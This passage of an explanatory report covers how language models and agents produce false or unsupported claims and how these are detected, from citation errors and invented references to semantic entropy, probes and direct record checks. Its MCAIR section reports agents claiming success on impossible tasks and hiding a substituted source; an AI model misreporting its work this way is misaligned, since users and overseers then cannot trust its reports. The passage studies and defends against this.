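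On the research questions, search cut wrong references from 38.6 to 7.0 per cent of claims for Claude and from 28.1 to 6.4 per cent for GPT-5.2. Claims that the source didn't support fell proportionally less, from 83.9 to 29.5 per cent for Claude and from 73.8 to 51.6 per cent for GPT-5.2. In one such error, a model correctly cited the paper that introduced SimpleQA but wrote that the test covers "time-sensitive knowledge", when its questions must have answers that don't change over time. One likely cause of these errors is that many papers are PDFs, which the models couldn't open from the search results. Fan and colleagues suggest that this affected GPT-5.2 more because it cited more research papers, while Claude cited more encyclopaedias.

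Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* also attributes higher FACTS scores to search, but FACTS tests models with and without search on different questions.

### When the document and the model disagree

Even the right page may not settle the answer, because a figure the model learned in training can outweigh the one on the page. Context-aware decoding, a 2024 method by Shi and colleagues, tries to correct this as the model picks each token. It runs the model twice, with and without the document, and favours tokens that the document made more likely. If p₁ is a token's probability with the document and p₀ its probability without, the token's new score is:

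p₁ × (p₁/p₀)^α

The developer chooses α, which sets the strength of the correction. Suppose that without the shop's returns page, the model gives "30" a probability of 0.6 and "14" a probability of 0.03. With the page, these become 0.5 and 0.4, so the wrong answer, "30", is still more likely. If α is 1, "14" scores 0.4 × (0.4/0.03), or 5.3, and "30" scores 0.5 × (0.5/0.6), or 0.42, so the right answer's score is about 13 times as high.

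Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Fidelity Boosting*, instead raise the score of every token that appears in the document. The simplest version adds a fixed amount δ to the token's raw score, which multiplies its odds against any token outside the document by e^δ. A context-aware version makes the boost larger when the document changes the model's predictions more:

δ = δ_min + (δ_max − δ_min) × D

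D measures how much the model's predictions differ with and without the document, from 0 (identical) to 1 (completely different). A token-aware version gives more of the boost to tokens that seem relevant, based on the model's attention and similarity of meaning.

The researchers tested these methods on three open-weight models with 7 to 13 billion parameters. One set of questions came with documents that agreed with what the models had learned, and another, NQ-Swap, with documents that contradicted it. The ranges below cover the three models:

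| Method | Accuracy when document and memory agree | Accuracy when they conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Context-aware decoding | 47.9–66.8% | 44.9–58.5% |
| Adaptive context-aware decoding | 39.7–48.4% | 73.8–86.5% |
| Context-Fidelity Boosting, token-aware | 60.1–73.4% | 11.1–35.7% |

Context-Fidelity Boosting did best when the document agreed with the model's memory and worst when they conflicted, probably because it raises the scores of the document's words without lowering the score of the remembered answer. The adaptive method, which varies its correction with the size of the disagreement, is much better at overriding memory. The main results leave out ordinary decoding, so they don't show how much any of these methods improves on it.

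Annotators also rated faithfulness on a mixed sample of news summaries and answers to NQ-Swap questions. Context-Fidelity Boosting scored 4.31 out of 5, compared with 4.03 for the adaptive method and 3.82 for the original. It may therefore suit summaries better than questions where the document contradicts what the model learned. All these methods need the model's raw scores, so a company that uses a closed model through its developer interface generally can't apply them.

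### When the document is the wrong one to follow

NQ-Swap creates conflicts by replacing the answer in each document with a different one. A model with an accuracy of 86.5 per cent therefore repeats the substituted answer that often. This is the right behaviour only if the user wants to know what the document states, rather than what is true.

When a model's memory and a document disagree, which to favour depends on how reliable each is. Suppose the model's memory is right about a subject 90 per cent of the time and web pages about it are right 80 per cent of the time, with independent errors. When they disagree and one of them is right, the odds are 0.9 × 0.2 to 0.1 × 0.8, or 9 to 4 in favour of memory. But if the source is a shop's own returns page, which is right 99 per cent of the time, the odds are 11 to 1 in favour of the page. Always following the document works for a contract or a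 returns page, but not for whatever a search happens to find.

A model can also look for more evidence. *Is Deep Research Reliable?* includes instructions for a model to search for independent support for a document's central figure, and to reject the document if it finds none or if the institution named as the source doesn't publish such work. This should catch many invented statistics, but it would also reject a page that is the only source for a true figure, such as a small shop's refund period.

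### Citation precision and recall

Two measures show whether citations do their job:

- Citation precision is the share of citations whose source supports the sentence they accompany.
- Citation recall is the share of sentences needing a source that have one or more citations supporting them.

Suppose an agent finds three pages about an invented museum, A, B and C, and writes three sentences:

| Sentence | Page cited | Pages that support it |
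|---|---|---|
| The museum opened in 1931. | A | A and B |
| It owns 4,000 clocks. | A | B |
| Entry has been free since 2015. | None | C |

One of the two citations is correct, so precision is 1/2. One of the three sentences has a citation that supports it, so recall is 1/3. *DeepTRACE* (2025) uses a stricter measure, citation thoroughness, which divides the correct citations by all the correct citations the agent could have given. The agent could have given four here, so thoroughness is 1/4. Every sentence is still faithful to the pages the agent found, so low scores can come from poor citing as well as from invented claims. Deleting the wrong citation would raise precision to 100 per cent but leave recall at 1/3.

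Hirsch and colleagues measured precision of 87.6 per cent and recall of 64.5 per cent in 50 reports by AI-Q, an open-source research system from Nvidia. In AI-Q, some agents search and take notes, and another, the orchestrator, writes the report. The researchers traced errors in 20 reports back through the system and found that 84.7 per cent began with the orchestrator. About 31 per cent of all the errors were hallucinations, meaning that the material an agent received didn't support what it wrote. Most of the others were missing or incomplete citations. Recall in these 20 reports was 58.7 per cent, which implies that roughly one sentence in eight was hallucinated. The judging model agreed with human labels on only 76 per cent of 50 test sentences, so these shares are approximate.

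Telling the orchestrator not to use information without a citation raised recall to 69.6 per cent and precision to 91.0. The standard errors on recall were three to four points, so chance may explain some of the gain in recall.

Onweller and colleagues got lower figures with a measure close to precision. For the closed models, the cited page supported the claim in 39 to 77 per cent of cases. Their software applies a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it, which probably makes the test stricter.

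When the researchers let the models search more, by raising the limit on tool calls from 2 to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 79 to 17 per cent for GPT-5.4 and from 80 to 58 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6. The pages the models found were still on topic, so the researchers attribute the drop to the difficulty of combining so many sources. Longer research may also produce more specific claims, which are harder to support.

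### References that don't exist

Models can also cite works that do not exist. In *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*, Linardon, Jarman and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write six literature reviews about mental disorders in June 2025, from plain prompts that supplied no documents. Of the 176 references it produced, 35 (19.9 per cent) were invented. Another 64 referred to real works but contained errors, most often in the DOI, the code that links to a publication. In all, 56 per cent were invented or inaccurate, although the paper's abstract gives the figure as nearly two-thirds.

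The model invented 6 per cent of its references on major depression, but 28 per cent on binge eating disorder and 29 per cent on body dysmorphic disorder, which researchers have studied less. Of the 33 invented references with a DOI, 21 linked to a real but unrelated article, so a reader who only checked that the link worked would have missed the problem. The study used one review for each prompt, and a second attempt might have given different rates.

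GPT-4o, now an old model, invented references at a rate close to the 18 per cent that *Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT* (Walters and Wilder, 2023) found for GPT-4. GPT-3.5 had invented 55 per cent. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (Naser, 2026) tested ten mostly smaller models without retrieval and found that the share of invented references ranged from 11.4 per cent for GPT-5-mini to 56.8 per cent for Claude Haiku 4.5. GPT-5-mini did far better than the older GPT-4o-mini (45.3 per cent), but Haiku 4.5 did worse than Haiku 3.5 (48.8 per cent). All ten models invented more references when asked for recent work than for foundational work. These rates are somewhat too high, because eight of 75 references labelled as invented turned out to be real when checked.

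Retrieval reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) notes that systems which look up references in scholarly databases consistently invent fewer. Rao and colleagues compared ten models and agents with search and found that 3 to 13 per cent of the links they gave had apparently never existed, though some may have been real pages missing from the archive used to check them. When the researchers gave three models a tool for testing links, the share of dead links fell to under 1 per cent. But a working link may still not support the claim it is cited for. In a test by Onweller and colleagues, virtually all of GPT-5.4's links worked, yet the pages supported only 48 per cent of its claims.

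## Can false or unsupported statements be caught before anyone relies on them?

Tests of long answers check every claim against outside evidence, but this is usually too slow and expensive for ordinary use. Researchers have therefore looked for warning signs in the model itself that are quicker and less expensive to check, such as answers that change from one attempt to the next or certain patterns in its internal activity. Agents allow another kind of check, because many of their claims are about files, payments and messages that software can inspect directly.

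### Asking the same question ten times

A model that doesn't know a fact will often give a different answer each time. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, turn this into a measurement with three steps:

1. Ask the model the same question several times. They used ten answers in their main experiments.
2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each entails the other, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one answer to a question about the capital of France.
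3. Calculate how widely the answers are spread across the groups.

The simplest version of the last step needs only the share of answers in each group, pₖ:

H = −Σ pₖ ln pₖ

If ten answers split into groups of seven, two and one, the groups contribute 0.25, 0.32 and 0.23 to the semantic entropy, for a total of 0.80 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). The entropy ranges from 0 when all ten answers agree to a maximum of ln 10, or 2.30, when all ten differ. *HalluScan* (2026) divides the entropy by this maximum to get a score between 0 and 1, which is 0.35 in this example.

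Semantic entropy targets wrong answers that are arbitrary, meaning they can change when the same question is asked again. When Farquhar and colleagues asked about the target of the drug sotorasib, a model sometimes correctly named the protein mutation KRAS G12C and sometimes named G12D instead. Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, semantic entropy scored 0.790 on how well it separated right answers from wrong ones, where guessing would score 0.5. Entropy calculated from the exact wording scored only 0.691, because it counts different phrasings of one answer as disagreement. The models are now old, so these figures are better evidence that grouping answers by meaning helps than of how well the method works today.

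Semantic entropy does not catch a false answer that a model gives consistently. If a model has learned Arizona's old deadline for confirming a ballot signature, it may give that deadline ten times out of ten, and its semantic entropy will be 0, the same as for ten correct answers. Kalai and colleagues tried a safeguard in which a model answers twice and abstains if the answers disagree. Roughly a third of GPT-5's wrong answers were the same both times, which suggests that consistent errors are common. Semantic entropy may also miss errors that follow a first fabrication, because samples that continue from the same false claim can agree with each other. This is a form of the snowballing that Chakrabarti studied.

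The grouping can also cause false alarms. A model was asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, and it answered "1998" in one sample and "1 October 1998" in others. Both are right, but the method put them in separate groups and flagged the answer.

The method takes more computation on long answers. To check biographies, Farquhar and colleagues split each one into claims, wrote questions that each claim would answer, and had the model answer every question three more times. At two questions per claim, a biography with 20 claims would need 120 extra answers.

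### Reading a model's internal activity

As a model processes each token, every layer of its network produces a long list of numbers called a hidden state. A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to predict something from these numbers, such as whether a claim is false. A linear probe multiplies each number in the hidden state h by a learned weight, adds up the results with a constant b, and converts the total into a probability:

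P(false) = σ(w·h + b), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

A total of 0 gives a probability of 50 per cent, a total of 2 gives 88 per cent, and a total of −2 gives 12 per cent.

*Grounding Probes* (2026) explains that researchers often prefer linear probes because these probes can recover only information that the hidden states already hold in a simple form, whereas a more complex classifier might compute the answer itself. The paper's probe uses the hidden states of a separate "observer" model as that model processes a finished response, so it could help check closed models, whose internal activity outsiders can't see.

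*Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) trains probes to predict semantic entropy from hidden states, which removes the need to generate many answers for each new question. Because the probes still predict how much the model's answers vary in meaning, they would presumably also miss false answers that the model gives consistently.

Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, instead trained probes on labels drawn from outside evidence. They had models write long, detailed answers, then used Claude Sonnet 4 with web search to check the names, dates, citations and similar details. They labelled a detail as hallucinated if the search did not support it or was inconclusive. As the model writes, the probe scores how likely each token is to be hallucinated. A detail takes the highest score among its tokens, because in "born in 2002" only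 the last digits may be wrong.

For Llama-3.3-70B, the linear probe had a discrimination of 0.87. Training a small set of extra weights inside the model as well raised this to 0.90. Semantic entropy, adapted for long answers, reached 0.71. The probes also detected wrong answers to mathematics problems, although their training covered only factual details.

The probes' scores measure agreement with labels that are sometimes wrong. A human annotator agreed with 84 per cent of a sample of 50. When the researchers planted 904 errors in paraphrased Wikipedia passages, the labelling system caught 81 per cent of them and wrongly flagged 16 per cent of the unchanged details.

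Farquhar and colleagues had found the opposite ranking. In their tests, a classifier trained on hidden states scored 0.687, well below semantic entropy, and did worse still on questions unlike its training data. The difference may come from the training material, since Farquhar and colleagues used 400 training questions from each set, while Obeso and colleagues drew on more than 20,000 prompts that called for long answers. Obeso and colleagues also found that probes trained on long answers worked well on short ones, but not the reverse. A developer using a probe therefore needs labelled examples that resemble the text it will check.

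A probe trained on labels from the web has some chance of catching consistent false beliefs, because those labels don't depend on whether the model's answers vary. But the probe's only input is the model's internal activity. If the model learned an outdated deadline exactly as it learned current ones, its hidden states may contain nothing that distinguishes them.

### Agents that report success without achieving it

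A model that invents a date may lack the information needed to get it right, but an agent that reports a failed download as a success has usually received an error message. In *MCAIR*, Xu, Song and colleagues (2026) tested whether a probe could detect such reports and prompt the agent to correct them. They call a report unfaithful if it claims or strongly implies that the agent completed the task when the log doesn't support this. The rule closely follows Guo and colleagues' definition of deception, but Xu and colleagues avoid that word because a log can't establish intent. A report that admits failure or discloses the use of a substitute source counts as faithful.

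One dataset contains 3,210 runs by agents based on three small open-weight models. In 1,431 runs, the agent completed a task that was possible. The remaining runs used tasks from Guo and colleagues that were impossible because a tool was broken or a file was missing or useless. The agents admitted this in 839 of those runs and reported success in 940. People labelled the reports on the impossible tasks.

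The probe combines three hidden states: one from the first step, which reflects the user's request, an average from the last two or three steps before the report, and one from the step that produces the report. Xu and colleagues compared it with two judging models, DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-4o-mini, which could read the log:

| Agent's model | Discrimination, best judge | Discrimination, MCAIR | MCAIR's flags that were right | Unfaithful reports MCAIR caught |
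|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 0.844 | 0.923 | 73.0% | 87.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.825 | 0.909 | 77.9% | 83.1% |
| Gemma3-12B | 0.838 | 0.934 | 75.2% | 83.6% |

Neither judge is a current model, so a newer one might close the gap. But the probe takes under 0.2 milliseconds once the hidden states are available, while a judge takes one to three seconds. It can also run after every step, and the average risk score was already higher in unfaithful runs before the agent wrote its report.

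The probe may partly be detecting impossible tasks rather than false reports, since every unfaithful report came from an impossible task and most faithful ones came from possible tasks. For Qwen3-14B, a probe that identified impossible tasks perfectly but couldn't distinguish honest reports on them from false ones would have a discrimination of about 0.82. MCAIR's was clearly higher, at 0.923, so even if it separated successful runs from false reports perfectly, it must have ranked false reports above honest admissions of failure about 78 per cent of the time.

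When the risk score passes 0.5 during a task, the software interrupts the agent and tells it to check whether it obtained the required file, whether a tool failed, and whether it used a substitute that it should disclose. The software applies the same threshold to the final report before the user sees it. If the score is too high, the agent receives its draft with an excerpt from the log and has up to two attempts to remove whatever the log doesn't support.

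Xu and colleagues tested this on two models under three sets of instructions. One told the agent not to give up, one was neutral, and one told it to report any limitations:

| Model and instructions | Unfaithful reports, no correction | With correction |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma3-12B, don't give up | 57.9% | 18.4% |
| Gemma3-12B, neutral | 57.9% | 19.3% |
| Gemma3-12B, report limitations | 37.7% | 14.0% |
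| Qwen3-8B, don't give up | 80.9% | 19.7% |
| Qwen3-8B, neutral | 73.6% | 16.4% |
| Qwen3-8B, report limitations | 33.1% | 9.8% |

The average fell from 57 to 16 per cent. The abstract gives the reduction as 40.6 per cent, but that is the fall in percentage points, and the relative reduction is about 71 per cent. Telling the agent to be honest produced a large part of the reduction on its own and required almost no extra resources.

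This experiment used only impossible tasks, where admitting failure is always right, so it doesn't show how often a false alarm would lead an agent to deny completing work it had completed. Corrected runs were 18 to 27 per cent shorter, partly because agents gave up sooner. Giving up sooner saves time on an impossible task but could be a fault on one that is merely difficult.

Some errors got through. One agent had to find an ingredient in a presentation that contained only random text. It answered "Philosopher's Stone", and the probe put the risk at 0.04 per cent. In another run, an agent couldn't find a document about the Human Genome Project and wrote its note from a different one. The probe flagged this repeatedly, but after every round of correction the report still didn't mention the substitution.

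The probe also performed poorly on unfamiliar kinds of task. When Xu and colleagues left web research out of the training data for the Qwen3-8B probe, its discrimination on those tasks was 0.498, no better than chance. Adding a small number of labelled examples raised it to 0.859.

### Why most flags can be wrong

Detectors look less impressive when false claims are rare. Suppose a model makes 1,000 claims, of which 5 per cent are false. A detector catches 90 per cent of the false claims and wrongly flags 10 per cent of the true ones:

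| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| False claims | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| True claims | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 140 | 860 | 1,000 |

Only 45 of the 140 flagged claims are false, so software that deleted every flagged claim would remove about two true claims for each false one. The flags can still help a person choose which claims to check, because a flagged claim has a 32 per cent chance of being false, compared with 0.6 per cent for an unflagged one. Someone with time to check 140 claims would find 45 errors by checking the flagged ones, but only about seven by picking claims at random.

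As models improve and make fewer false claims, a larger share of a detector's flags will be wrong. If only 1 per cent of the claims were false, only about one in 12 of the same detector's flags would be right. MCAIR's results also depend on how common unfaithful reports are. Nearly a third of its test runs were unfaithful, and 73 per cent of the probe's flags for Qwen3-14B were right. The published figures for that model imply that the probe wrongly flagged about 15 per cent of faithful reports. If only 5 per cent of reports were unfaithful, about a quarter of its flags would be right.

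Monitors that read a model's internal activity may still become more necessary. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies how models work internally, considers it increasingly urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy these monitors. Monitors that read only a model's output and written reasoning may catch less as models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning.

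### Checking the record directly

Software can check many of an agent's claims against the actual result instead of estimating whether the agent is wrong. For example, if a shop's customer-service agent reports, "I cancelled order 118, refunded £60 and emailed the customer," software can check whether each of those actions happened.

| Claim | Record | What the record shows |
|---|---|---|
| It cancelled order 118. | Order database | The order's status is "cancelled". |
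| It refunded £60. | Payment database | The refund was £6. |
| It emailed the customer. | Log of the email tool | The message is waiting to be sent. |

The first claim is true, the second is false, and the third goes beyond what the log records. Establishing this doesn't require a probe or a second opinion.

Reading the final state of a database catches errors the agent never noticed. A check of order 118 alone would miss an accidental cancellation of order 119, so a thorough check compares the whole database before and after the task. Checking the final state can also trigger a repair. In Lin and colleagues' example of the lights, a command fails one time in ten. If the agent then checks the lights and retries once when they are still on, the failure rate drops to one in 100, provided the two failures are independent.

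For code, the equivalent is to run tests. The software should run them itself and record the results, since an agent's statement that the tests passed is one of the claims being checked. It should also use tests that the agent can't edit. Passing tests are evidence only for what they cover. The plugin mentioned earlier, for example, worked with a stand-in but hung in the real program.

A developer can also require every claim in a work report to cite a log entry. Software can confirm that the entry exists, and a checker such as FaithDetector, the detector for coding reports, can judge whether it supports the claim. The agent has to remove any claim without an entry or mark it as unconfirmed. This doesn't help find omissions, because a report that leaves out a failed step contains no claim about it to check. To find those, software has to search the log for errors that the report doesn't mention.

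### When is a check worth its cost?

Even a direct check takes time or money. Let p be the chance that a claim is wrong, L the loss from acting on it if it is, and c the cost of checking. A check that catches every error is worth making before acting if:

pL > c

If the check catches only a share d of errors, the condition becomes dpL > c. Asking the same model again takes little effort, but d is small when the model consistently holds a false belief, so checking the source may be more worthwhile even though it takes more effort.

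The following examples give every claim a 5 per cent chance of being wrong:

| Claim | Loss if wrong | Expected loss | Cost of check | Check first? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A chatbot's answer about when a nearby café opens | £4 for a wasted walk | £0.20 | £0.25 | No |
| The bank details for a payment that nobody can reverse | £2,000 | £100 | £2 | Yes |
| An assumption at step 3 of a 60-step plan | £28.50 to redo 57 steps | £1.43 | £0.25 | Yes |
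| The same assumption at step 58 | £1 to redo two steps | £0.05 | £0.25 | No |

A detector can change these decisions by changing p. If the detector in the earlier example flags the café's opening time, the chance of an error rises to 32 per cent and the expected loss to £1.29, so the user should look it up. If it doesn't flag the bank details, the chance of an error falls to 0.6 per cent, but the expected loss is still almost £12, so a £2 phone call to the supplier is still worthwhile. An imperfect detector can therefore help users decide which claims to check when a mistake would lose them little money, but it can't replace a check on a large payment.

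The timing of a check matters as much as the size of the possible loss. Checking the bank details after the payment would reveal the mistake but would not recover the money. If the bank could reverse the payment for £10, the expected loss would be only 50p, and the agent could reasonably pay first and check afterwards.

The estimates of p and L will be rough. A model's stated confidence is often a poor guide to p, so a developer would do better to use the agent's error rate on similar tasks. For irreversible actions, requiring a check every time may be simpler than letting the agent estimate the risk.

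In a long plan, the loss from a false assumption grows with the number of steps that depend on it. If each step costs 50p, a 25p check is worth making once more than ten later steps rely on the assumption. If one of those steps is a £400 order for made-to-measure shelves, the expected loss rises by £20, so the agent should read the shop's returns page before ordering, even if no other step depends on the refund.
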